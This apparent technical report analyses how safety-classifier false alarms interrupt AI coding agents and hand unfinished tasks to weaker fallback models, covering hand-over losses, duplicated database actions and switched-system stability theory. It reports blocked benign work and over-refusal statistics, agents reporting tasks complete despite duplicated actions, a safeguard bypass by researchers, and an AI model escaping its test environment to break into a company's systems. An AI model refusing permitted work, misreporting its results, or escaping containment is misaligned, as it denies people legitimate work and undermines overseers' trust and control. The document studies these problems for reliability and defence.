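The 0.38% row uses the refusal rate of the 2025 system, which covers all production traffic and may include correct refusals, so it's only a rough guide. Even so, a rate that most chat users would hardly notice could interrupt two in five jobs the size of the login migration. For a 2,000-call run to have only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one call in 39,000.

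At launch, Anthropic reported from early data that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback. This figure doesn't give *p* because it counts sessions, not calls. A 5% session rate would mean a rate of about 0.05% per call if every session had 100 calls, about 0.5% if every session had ten, and 5% if every session had one. Real sessions vary in length, and some of the fallbacks were correct. Anthropic also estimated at launch that its separate safeguard on frontier model development would affect 0.03% of traffic, but that figure doesn't cover the cybersecurity or biology classifiers.

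The independence assumption also fails, because each call in an agent loop contains nearly all the text of the one before. If the classifier passed or flagged that text once, it will probably do the same again. Without knowing how strong this dependence is, we can use *p* only to set loose bounds on the chance of a false alarm during a run. At 0.05% per call, the chance of at least one in 2,000 calls could be as low as 0.05%, if 0.05% of runs are flagged on every call and the rest never are, or as high as 100%, if every run is flagged exactly once.

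The average number of false alarms per run is *Np* in either case, which here is one. If the runs with any false alarms average 20 each, only one run in 20 has any. Retained context therefore tends to concentrate false alarms in fewer runs, where it makes them much more persistent.

A more useful formula works with the first flag. Let *h*ₙ be the chance of a flag on call *n*, given that there has been none before. The chance of at least one flag is then

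1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ),

where the product covers every call in the job. This holds without independence. Most of the risk on a given call comes from its new text and from how that text combines with what is already in the context. Suppose the login job has 100 calls that edit forms, each with a risk of 0.01%, and 40 that write security tests, each with a risk of 1%. The chance of an interruption is 34%, almost all of it from the tests. A developer who estimated the risk from ordinary coding would expect about 1.4%.

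Subagents add calls quickly. A run with 500 subagents making 200 calls each has 100,000 calls, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per call it would average 50 false alarms. If all the subagents start from the same project instructions, one phrase there that sets off the classifier could stop all of them.

The number of flags that developers record also depends on what the system does after a flag. Once Claude Code has moved a session to the fallback model, the primary model's classifier has nothing more to check, so the log may show a single flag. A badly written loop that keeps resending the same request could produce dozens of flags. Two teams doing the same work with the same classifier could therefore report very different rates, so comparisons should count interrupted jobs as well as flags.

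### Reports from users and evaluators

Public evidence on false alarms is limited. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* that audits of medical language models mostly test for unsafe answers, not for harmless questions that go unanswered. Most of the public evidence on Fable comes from user complaints, small tests and benchmark results.

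In the best-known complaint, Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He wrote in issue 66657 of Claude Code's public bug tracker that the context contained no project files or tool calls (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

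Famulare suspected that the classifier was reacting to material that Claude Code sends with every request. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) lists this material as the system prompt, the tool definitions and the names of connected servers, one of which was "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections". A biology classifier could plausibly react to that name. The explanation fits Anthropic's later warning about first requests, but it is one user's diagnosis, and Hyrax sells code review tools. Something else about the account could also have contributed, since Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into the safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

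If Famulare was right, his case is an extreme example of dependence between calls. Every request he sent contained the same server name, so his false-alarm rate was close to 100%. Other people's rate may have been close to zero, in which case an average over both groups would not describe either accurately.

A small unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found similarly large differences between subjects. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, each in a separate run of Claude Code. The classifier blocked 43 questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

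The 45 unblocked questions also went through Claude Code, so its standard instructions can't have triggered the classifier on every account. But 45 questions are too few to estimate *p* well in these subjects. If *p* were 5% per call, 45 calls in a row would still pass about one time in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 calls without a flag.

The classifier also let through all 15 questions on computer security. The test's author suggests that the classifier may target code and operations more than concepts, though 15 questions are too few to establish this. If it does, coding agents would trigger it more often than students would, because agents write the code that textbooks only describe.

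Individual engineers reported similar problems in ordinary software work. Osmani lists a statistics calculator for clinical trial data among the harmless requests that Fable's safeguards sent to Opus.

Benchmark tasks come closer to the conditions of a long run. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw fallback on roughly 8% of tasks in its index of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Evaluators reported a refusal rate of about 35% on the long tasks of Agents' Last Exam, with switches to Opus 4.8 partway through. Both figures are higher than the 5% of sessions Anthropic reported.

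The 35% could come from accumulation over many calls or from the tasks' subject matter, since they include a lot of science, which triggered the launch classifiers even in one-question tests. To separate the effect of length from that of subject, evaluators would need to run short and long versions of the same work and record which text was new when the flag occurred. The mid-task switches are equally consistent with flags on the agent's own output and flags on a file that the agent had just opened.

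*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security group Talos, describes an incident response case in which text written by another agent played a part. It reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused the forensic request. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself.

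Evidence from a break-in consists largely of what the intruder did and wrote, and here the intruder was an AI model. An agent that reads such evidence takes in real attack code, so it is reasonable for a classifier that checks everything the model reads to flag it. Yet Anthropic's list for Fable classes log analysis and incident response as benign uses. Bianco's account is secondhand, doesn't name the cloud model and doesn't specify whether a classifier or the model itself refused. It shows that a refusal can delay urgent defensive work, but not how often this happens.

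### What changed after launch

Anthropic began adjusting the classifiers within days of launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" caused a downgrade the day after launch, but no longer did by the time the article appeared later that week. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, had called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

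When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that it said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic had trained the classifier after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases.

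Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts on the changes, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Users should see the difference mainly on health and educational questions. By design, the classifier still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and drug development.

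The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own tests and counts all fallbacks, including correct ones. The update reached Anthropic's apps and API before it reached the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a while the same agent could have had different false-alarm rates depending on where its developer bought access to the model.

Cybersecurity flags, which matter most for the login job, fell with Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the release as a response to customers' concerns as much as an improvement in the model. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as expecting "around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cyber safeguards in Claude Code, compared with those on Fable 5. Kelly then restates this as 60% fewer false positives, but the drop in interventions could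 also include attacks that the classifier no longer stops. If Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the stricter July classifier, part of the improvement only reverses July's increase.

If the full 60% reduction applied to false alarms on each call, a rate of 0.05% would fall to 0.02%. The chance of at least one false alarm in 2,000 independent calls would drop from 63% to 33%. A run of 5,000 calls would bring it back to 63%, so longer runs could cancel the gain.

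Anthropic's billing rules also hint at which classifiers make the most mistakes. The company charges for refusals that arrive before any output if they concern biology, frontier model development or the extraction of reasoning. It says this is because its false-alarm rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish the rates, but cybersecurity isn't on the list, so a harmless cybersecurity request from a coding agent was evidently more likely to set off a false alarm than a harmless biology request from a biologist's agent.

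### Self-assessment and the 1% rate

Anthropic has also reported that self-assessment, in which a model judges whether a conversation is potentially harmful, detected 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

This rate is useful for later review. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would find 780 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so about one flag in 14 would be correct. Reviewers or a second automated check could then examine 10,770 conversations instead of a million. People whose harmless conversations were flagged would lose nothing during the review.

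If the same check ran on every call and each flag switched the agent to a weaker model, 76% of harmless 140-call jobs would switch at least once, assuming the calls are independent. Context retained between calls would probably lower that share, but it would also make it harder to return the affected jobs to the primary model. The 1% flag rate might not hold for single calls either, because the classifier would have to judge call 7, for example, from only part of the conversation.

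Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more harmful conversations. To limit switches to 5% of harmless 140-call jobs under the same assumption, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.037% per call, a 27-fold reduction. At that threshold, self-assessment would almost certainly find fewer than 78% of the harmful conversations.

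## What is lost when a weaker model takes over an unfinished task?

When a classifier interrupts an agent, the fallback model usually does not receive the private reasoning that the primary model wrote before acting. It may also have no record of the step that was under way when the classifier fired. It does receive most of the conversation, and the files and databases that the agent has changed stay as they are.

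### What the fallback model receives

Suppose an agent is running on Fable 5.1 when a classifier flags its work as cybersecurity, and Opus 4.8 takes over. If the flag comes before Fable has written any of its next answer, Opus 4.8 gets the same request Fable got, including the earlier messages, tool calls and tool results, and no step is left half finished.

Opus 4.8 does not receive Fable 5.1's reasoning when it takes over a task. Claude models can reason before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning in separate thinking blocks, which the agent's software can send back on later calls. Anthropic allows only Fable 5.1 and the related Mythos 5.1 to read the blocks that Fable 5.1 wrote, so the API drops them from requests to Opus 4.8. It also drops thinking blocks when Opus 5.5 hands over to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and when Sonnet 5.5 hands over to Sonnet 5. The fallback model can see what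 the primary model did, but it can see the reasons only if they also appear in ordinary text.

If the classifier interrupts a streaming response partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text but receives nothing else from that answer, not even a tool call that Fable had completed. If the response is non-streaming, the API leaves out the partial answer, and Opus answers the request from scratch.

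The agent's software then has to clean up the history before the next API request. Anthropic tells developers to drop the reasoning from before the switch and any client-side tool calls, which are requests for the developer's own software to do something, such as run a command. Server-side tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's systems during the request, and calls to them stay in the history only if their results are there too. The software must also leave the hand-over marker in place. If it moves or removes the marker and sends reasoning from both sides of it, the API rejects the request.

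Developers who write their own retry code can also cause repeated actions. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a token, valid for five minutes, that refunds the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache. If server-side tools have already run, the token works only when the fallback model continues the partial answer, which keeps those tools from running again. But the model can't continue a partial answer if the request requires a fixed output format or forces it to use a tool. The developer then has to retry without the token, and the completed tools run again and cost money again. The added cost of a web search is small, but a tool that changes something could make the change twice.

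### Four kinds of task corruption

Task corruption is damage that an interruption or hand-over does to an unfinished task. Anthropic's rules imply four kinds and how each could happen, but only experiments can show whether they do.

The first model's plan can get lost. Suppose that on call 30 of the login job, Fable decides to keep the old sessions table until every user has logged in again, but explains this only in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 later deletes the table because it looks unused, which logs out everyone who still depended on it.

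*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured what happens when a model inherits work without an explanation. The researchers interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had three open-weight models take over, sometimes with the full record of earlier steps and sometimes with only the edited files. The code was already correct at 61 of these points. The successors broke it in 5% to 23% of those cases when they had only the files, depending on the model, and in 3% to 7% when they had the full record. A fallback model normally has the visible history, so the lower range is the better guide unless the software has cleared that history.

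An action can also end up half done or done twice. If the classifier stops Fable in the middle of a tool call, that call never runs, even though an earlier action may depend on it. For example, if Fable has renamed a database column but not yet updated the login code that reads it, the login page stays broken until another model fixes the code. If an action succeeds but the fallback model has no record of it, that model may repeat it.

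The finished product can combine two incompatible approaches. Fable might store login sessions in the database, while Opus, without Fable's reasons for that choice, writes the remaining pages to use signed cookies. Each half could still pass its own tests. This kind of corruption is mostly deduced from the rules rather than observed, because experiments on coding agents usually score the final code by running tests. KC and Budathoki acknowledge that their tests don't measure how easy the code is to maintain.

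The nearest evidence comes from chat. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) paired nine models in every combination, with one model writing all but the last turn of a conversation and the other writing the last. They ran each pair on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. When the questions were about a passage of text, the second model sometimes stuck to the first model's earlier answers even though it could have checked the passage. This should make the second model less likely to mix its own approach with the first model's, but it also carries the first model's mistakes forward.

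Finally, the fallback model may attempt work that is too hard for it and produce something that looks finished. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required fitting peaks in laboratory measurements, in which the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B took over from GPT-5.6 Sol. 30% of the way through, Sol had inspected the data but hadn't worked out what the horizontal axis meant. When Qwen took over at that point, it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinate system and failed. When it took over at 45%, after Sol had found the right conversion, it passed. Someone who saw only the fitted peaks from the failed run might not have noticed the mistake.

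### A database migration interrupted at table 17

An agent on Fable 5.1 is migrating 40 database tables for an online shop, and its progress file lists 16 finished tables. Table 17 holds payments in dollars, and the new system needs cents. In one streaming response, Fable writes three things:

- a sentence announcing that it will convert the payments table
- a tool call that multiplies every amount in the table by 100
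- a tool call that adds "payments converted; next, dump all password hashes from users" to the progress file

To save time, the agent's software starts each tool call as soon as Fable finishes writing it. The first command runs and converts a payment of 12.50 dollars to 1,250 cents. The classifier then reacts to the phrase about password hashes, which the next table contains, and stops the response before Fable finishes writing the second tool call.

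| Part of the job | What has happened | What Opus 4.8 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tables 1 to 16 | The agent converted them | The earlier commands and results |
| Announcement about table 17 | Fable wrote it | The full sentence |
| Command that multiplies by 100 | It ran successfully | Nothing |
| Progress note for table 17 | It never reached the file | Nothing |

Running the conversion command again turns a payment of 12.50 dollars, already stored as 1,250 cents, into 125,000 cents. But running it looks like the obvious next step to Opus 4.8, which has a sentence announcing the conversion and a progress file that ends at table 16.

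A careful model would inspect the table first, but that may not answer the question, because an amount of 1,250 could mean 1,250 dollars or 1,250 cents. If the table is large, the first command may also still be running, and the database may show the old amounts until the command finishes.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking can't solve this second problem unless there is a known limit on how long a command can remain in progress. An agent that has to complete its task within *T* minutes may get no reply to a command. If the command never ran, the agent has to resend it before the deadline. But if the command is merely slow and takes effect after *T* minutes, every check before then gives the same result as if it had never run. The agent therefore resends it in this case too, and the command takes effect twice.

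The software can avoid the repeat in the payments example by waiting for the whole response before it runs any tool. The classifier would then stop the response before the amounts changed, and Opus would convert them for the first time. A non-streaming request has the same effect for client-side tools, because the software receives nothing until the response is complete. But waiting doesn't help with a crash or a lost connection. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a tool call that times out may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without showing up in a later check.

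### Idempotency keys and checkpoints

An idempotency key is a label that makes a repeated action harmless. In the payments example, the agent could send the key "payments-dollars-to-cents" with the command. The database would add the key to a list of completed migrations and multiply the amounts in a single transaction, so that either both changes happen or neither does. If Opus sent the command again with the same key, the database would find the key on the list and change nothing. If the first command were still running, a typical database would make the second one wait.

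The key and the change need to be in the same transaction. Otherwise, a crash between them could leave converted amounts with no key on the list, and the next attempt would convert them again.

Li tested keys in 25,930 runs with nine models on simulated services, including a billing system, a database and email. In some runs, a request succeeded but the reply got lost. In others, the request took effect late or arrived twice. When every action that changed something accepted a key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it tried again.

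Without help, weaker models repeated actions more often. After a lost reply, six frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs and two weaker models in 18%, mainly because the stronger models checked before retrying. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task complete, so the shop's owner might wake up to a report that all 40 tables were fine.

Each of these runs used one model throughout. In a hand-over, two models have to use the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. If the software treats Opus as a new agent, or if Opus tries again in the next time period, the key changes and the database runs the command twice. A key based on the command's content can also change, because Opus may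 write the same conversion in slightly different words. A key taken from the migration plan, with one fixed label for each table, is safer.

A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's progress. Before the payments command runs, the software writes "payments: started" and the key to a file, and afterward it writes "payments: done". If Opus finds the first entry without the second, it has to check the database's list of keys before doing anything else. The software should write these entries because a classifier can interrupt a model while it is writing notes. A fixed entry is also less likely to trigger the classifier than a note such as "dump all password hashes".

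*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested how keys and checkpoints work together. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through an agent system and deliberately caused crashes and other faults, running 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The full system had keys, a log of every action and a recovery step that checked the target to find out what had happened. In 200 tests in which a crash or a repeated request could cause a duplicate, the full system repeated no actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117.

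When Xu turned off only the recovery step, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came after an action had taken effect, the system couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. Similarly, a key would stop Opus from multiplying the payments twice, but Opus would still need to check the database before marking table 17 as done.

With all these protections, the system had about one-seventh the throughput of the version with the fewest safeguards. That slowdown hardly matters for 40 tables, but it could matter for an agent that makes thousands of quick changes.

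### Experiments on changing models partway through

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a stronger model's advantage remains after a weaker model takes over its task. The study used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and switched models after different numbers of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 handed over to Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to Luna. The weaker model always inherited the edited files, but the amount of history it received varied. The experiment took 58,000 runs, including some that switched from the weaker model to the stronger one.

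The following table gives the share of tasks that passed, averaged over seven switch points. It includes only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

| Who did the work | Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Hand-over with edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Hand-over with a summary by the weaker model | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Hand-over with a summary by the stronger model | 66.8% | 79.8% |
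| Hand-over with the full history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

With the full history, Haiku kept about half of Opus's advantage and Luna kept about four-fifths of Sol's. Without any history, Haiku kept 28% and Luna kept 53%. The weaker models also needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps to finish without any history as they did with a summary from the stronger model, probably because they had to rediscover what it had already found.

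The summaries did about as well as the full history, which suggests that one round of compaction loses little on tasks of this size. But the tasks were short, taking the stronger models only 18 to 35 steps on average when they worked alone. An agent that runs for days may compact its context many times, and this experiment doesn't show how those losses add up.

A real fallback could go worse than these results suggest. Ganz and colleagues switched models only between completed steps, so no command was interrupted or left unrecorded. Their full history also included the stronger model's reasoning, which Anthropic's API would usually drop. But Opus 4.8 may be closer in ability to Fable than Haiku 4.5 is to Opus 4.7, which would make the loss smaller.

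Some evidence suggests that the first model's reasoning itself helps the second model. In *AgentBaton*, Li and colleagues gave the second model the earlier history either directly in its context or in a searchable log file. Putting the history in context usually worked better when the first model was GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which show their full reasoning. The results were mixed when it was GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't. The researchers suggest that the missing reasoning may partly explain the difference, but they didn't test this separately.

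The timing of the hand-over made a large difference too. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, Sol passed 68.1% alone and Qwen 29.2%. With the history in its context, Qwen passed 54.9% when it took over 30% of the way through Sol's run, and 66.4% when it took over at 75%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen scored lower after the early hand-over, passing 64.0% of tasks when it inherited the first 30% of Sol's conversation, compared with 69.7% alone. When it received a log file instead, it scored the same as it did alone.

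Li and colleagues found that hand-overs tended to succeed once the stronger model had built and tested a working version and left a narrow problem to solve. A classifier triggers the switch regardless of this progress. In the login job, the flag came at call 140, when most of the design was probably settled, but a suspicious phrase in a project file could cause the same switch on the first call.

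The last part of a task can also be the hardest. Ganz and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements one at a time. The weaker Claude model kept only 31% of the stronger one's advantage, because the task became fully clear only after the hand-over.

Returning the task to the stronger model may not fully restore performance. When a weaker model started a SWE-bench task and the stronger one took over with the full history, the stronger model recovered only 47% of its advantage in the Claude pair and 36% in the GPT pair. With the edited files alone, it recovered 64% and 84%. The weaker model's history seems to have hurt the stronger model's performance, even though a stronger model's history helps a weaker one. In a real fallback, the history would include some of the stronger model's own earlier work, so it might recover more.

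### When a hand-over helps

A new model can also catch mistakes that the first one missed. On DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5 passed 67.3% of tasks alone and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 60.2%. When Opus started and Luna finished, they passed 76.1%, ten more tasks than Opus alone. Li and colleagues also found gains with three other stronger models. However, a trained detector chose when to hand over each task, and a safety classifier would not choose so well. The tasks also had a two-hour limit, so part of the gain may have come from Luna finishing faster.

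*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) tested switching from a cheaper model to a stronger one, rather than to a weaker one, on simulated household tasks. The stronger model often completed tasks that the cheaper one had failed. The pair solved 159 of 274 tasks when a learned rule decided when to switch, compared with 137 when the switch always came at the same step.

In chat, the weaker model sometimes did better when a stronger model had written the earlier turns. Khraishi and colleagues found that switching models for the last turn changed the success rate on an instruction-following test by −8 to +13 percentage points, compared with using the second model throughout. The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the early turns and the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the last one.

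A refusal may be worse than a hand-over. If the classifier's flag ended in a refusal at table 17, the shop would have 17 tables in the new format and 23 in the old one until someone arrived in the morning. Some jobs are handed to a weaker model and later refused anyway. Anthropic warns that after a biology flag has moved a Claude Code session from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5, later biology flags end in refusals.

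A simple model can compare the two outcomes. Let *q* be the chance that the fallback model finishes the job correctly, *V* the value of a correct result, *D* the damage from a wrong result that looks finished, and *S* the cost of leaving the job unfinished until morning. Continuing is better than stopping when

*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* > −*S*, or equivalently *D* < (*qV* + *S*) / (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 65.6%, Haiku's pass rate with the full history, continuing is better when *D* is less than about 1.9*V* + 2.9*S*. The login job probably meets this condition, because the developer can test and review the code in the morning before anyone uses it. The payments job may not, because the shop could charge customers 100 times too much overnight. For that job, stopping is better unless the half-migrated database is already costing the shop a lot of money.

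## What does switched-system theory say about changing models?

An agent can lose some progress at each hand-over. If the task can also return to the primary model, it may switch between models many times, and the models then have to make enough progress between switches to make up for those losses. Control engineers face a similar problem in aircraft, power systems and cars, where software switches between several ways of running a machine. They have worked out exact conditions for systems with known equations, but for agents the same mathematics is only a rough guide.

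A switched system has several ways of behaving, called modes, and a switching signal that selects which mode is active at each moment. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give the example of an air-conditioned room, which has two modes because the air conditioner is either on or off. The room's state, meaning the information needed to predict what it will do next, is roughly its temperature. In the login job, the modes would be Fable and Opus, and the state would include the conversation, the files and the database. The classifier and the return rule, which decides when the task goes back to Fable, would together produce the switching signal.

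A system is stable here if its state stays close to a target after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it. For an agent, the target would be a correctly completed task, and the distance from it would be the work still undone or wrong.

### Two stable modes can be unstable together

It seems natural that switching between two stable modes should be stable too. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, gives a counterexample with a state of only two numbers, *x* and *y*. A prime marks a rate of change:

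Mode 1: *x*′ = −0.1*x* + *y*, *y*′ = −10*x* − 0.1*y*

Mode 2: *x*′ = −0.1*x* + 10*y*, *y*′ = −*x* − 0.1*y*

In either mode alone, the point (*x*, *y*) spirals clockwise into the origin. A full turn takes about two seconds and brings the point about 18% closer. In mode 1 the spiral is tall and narrow, so the point is about three times as far from the origin when it crosses the vertical axis as when it crosses the horizontal one. In mode 2 the spiral is wide and flat.

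If mode 1 is active in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the plane and mode 2 in the other two, a point that starts one unit to the right of the origin moves down along the long side of mode 1's spiral and reaches the vertical axis about three units from the origin. It then follows the long side of mode 2's spiral to the horizontal axis, about nine units from the origin. After a full turn, the point is 82 times as far from the origin as when it started. After ten seconds, its distance has grown by a factor of more than three billion.

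If the two modes swap quarters of the plane, the point follows the short side of each spiral, and after a full turn it is less than 1% of its original distance from the origin. It now approaches the origin faster than it would under either mode alone, whereas the earlier rule sent it to infinity, even though both rules use the same modes and switch equally often.

Something similar could happen to an agent. Suppose Fable and Opus could each finish the login job alone, but they store sessions in incompatible ways. If each model starts its turn by rewriting the other's work, repeated switching could keep the job from ever being finished.

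Tests of a few switching patterns can't rule out instability, even when the equations are known. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern of switches and still not be stable under all patterns. So even testing hand-overs at every regular interval would not guarantee stability when a classifier triggers them irregularly.

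### Measuring the remaining error

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function. This is a number *V*, calculated from the system's state, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system runs. (Here *V* measures error, not the value of a finished job.) With such a function, engineers can prove that the system reaches its target without having to calculate the path it takes.

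For Branicky's mode 1, a suitable function is *V*₁ = 10*x*² + *y*², which falls by about 18% every second. For mode 2, *V*₂ = *x*² + 10*y*² falls at the same rate. Each function can rise while the other mode is active, which makes the instability possible.

If a single *V* falls in every mode, it is a common Lyapunov function, and the system is stable however often it switches. Lin and Antsaklis note that linear systems have such a function whenever every mode is stable and the modes commute, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference. Migrating 40 unrelated database tables to a fixed specification comes close to meeting this condition, because it matters little which model converts which table. The login job doesn't, because a decision about sessions on one page affects all the others.

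When no common Lyapunov function is available, engineers can give each mode its own, a method called multiple Lyapunov functions that Branicky introduced in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (1993). A mode's function may rise while another mode is in control, as long as its value each time the mode takes over is lower than when the mode last gave up control. This condition keeps the state from growing without limit, and somewhat stronger versions guarantee that the state reaches the target. The result also holds for systems that move in separate steps, as an agent does from call to call.

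Suppose Fable hands the login job to Opus with 12 failing tests. The number climbs to 20 while Opus rearranges the code, but is down to 9 when Fable takes over again. That would satisfy the condition for Fable despite the temporary rise. Opus would have to pass a similar check each time it took over.

### How long does each model need?

The dwell time is how long a system stays in one mode before it switches again. Suppose that *V* falls at a rate *λ* within each mode, so that after a time *τ* it has shrunk to *e*^(−*λτ*) of its starting value, and that a switch multiplies *V* by at most *μ*. A stay followed by a switch then reduces the error if

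*μe*^(−*λτ*) < 1, or equivalently *τ* > ln(*μ*) / *λ*.

In Branicky's example, *λ* is 0.2 per second, and changing from one mode's function to the other's can multiply the measured error by as much as 10. Any dwell time above 11.5 seconds therefore guarantees stability. The unstable rule switches every half second, about 23 times as often as the dwell-time condition allows. The rule with the quarters swapped switches just as often but is stable, because each of its switches divides the measured error by 10. A system can violate the condition and still be stable because the condition is based on the worst case, in which every switch increases the measured error by the largest possible factor.

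For an agent, it makes more sense to count calls than seconds. Suppose each call removes 10% of the remaining error and each hand-over doubles it. These numbers are invented. After *n* calls and one hand-over, the error is smaller than before if

2 × 0.9^*n* < 1, or equivalently *n* > ln(2) / −ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6.

Seven calls between switches therefore meet the dwell-time condition, but six do not. With seven, the error shrinks by only about 4% from one switch to the next, so halving it takes about 110 calls, compared with seven calls if there are no switches. A job that meets the condition may still be far too slow to finish overnight.

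A classifier won't wait politely for seven calls, so a rule about averages is more useful. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, consider systems that sometimes switch quickly, as long as they don't do so too often. A system has an average dwell time of *τ*ₐ if the number of switches *N* in any period of length *T* satisfies

*N* ≤ *N*₀ + *T* / *τ*ₐ.

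The constant *N*₀, called the chatter bound, allows a burst of extra switches. Hespanha and Morse proved that for any finite set of stable linear modes, a long enough average dwell time guarantees stability, whatever the chatter bound. They also extended the result to certain nonlinear systems, and Lin and Antsaklis state a version for systems that evolve in discrete steps. In the agent example, the average dwell time must exceed the same 6.6 calls.

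The theorem was meant for supervisors, programs that choose among several controllers for a process whose exact behavior is unknown. Earlier proofs about many of these programs relied on showing that the switching eventually stops, but measurement noise can keep it going. An agent's flags may not stop either, so a result that holds even under endless switching suits an agent better.

However, a burst of switches can considerably delay a short job. If the average dwell time is ten calls and the chatter bound is 5, the burst can multiply the error by up to 2⁵, or 32. In the worst case, the agent then needs about 96 calls to bring the error back to its starting level. This delay doesn't matter over an infinite run, but the login job had made only 140 calls when the classifier fired, and 96 is most of that.

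A gap between switches that is safe as a minimum may not be safe as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a bound guarantees stability for fixed dwell times but not for average ones. The 6.6-call figure above avoids this problem because its calculation counts every switch and every call. But if a developer found by testing that gaps of at least five calls were harmless, gaps averaging five calls might still be harmful.

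### When the fallback model makes no progress

All of this assumes that the error falls in every mode. A fallback model that doesn't understand the task may increase the error with every call, in which case using it for longer does more damage. Lin and Antsaklis warn that a machine with a failed controller or a faulty sensor can similarly become unstable if it stays in the bad mode too long or enters it too often.

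Zhai and colleagues (2001), in *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems*, used average dwell time to study mixtures of stable and unstable modes. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, credit that work for the idea of also limiting how long the unstable modes are active. They give this condition for stability:

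(1 + *λ*ᵤ/*λ*ₛ)*ρ* + ln(*μ*) / (*λ*ₛ*τ*ₐ) < 1.

Here *ρ* is the long-run share of time spent in unstable modes, *λ*ᵤ is the rate at which the error grows in them, and *λ*ₛ is the rate at which it falls in stable ones. When the system spends no time in unstable modes, *ρ* is zero and the condition becomes *τ*ₐ > ln(*μ*)/*λ*ₛ, the same threshold as before.

Suppose a call to the primary model removes 10% of the error, a call to the fallback model adds 2%, and each switch doubles the error. A round trip has two switches, so with *f* fallback calls and *p* primary calls the job comes out ahead if

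4 × 1.02^*f* × 0.9^*p* < 1.

Each switch takes 6.58 primary calls to offset, and each fallback call takes 0.188. Two switches and 20 fallback calls therefore take 2 × 6.58 + 20 × 0.188 = 16.9, so the primary model needs at least 17 calls. With 200 fallback calls, it needs at least 51. Liu and colleagues build their theory around a running total of this kind, which they call a hybrid timer. It increases with every switch and with time spent in unstable modes, and decreases with time spent in stable ones.

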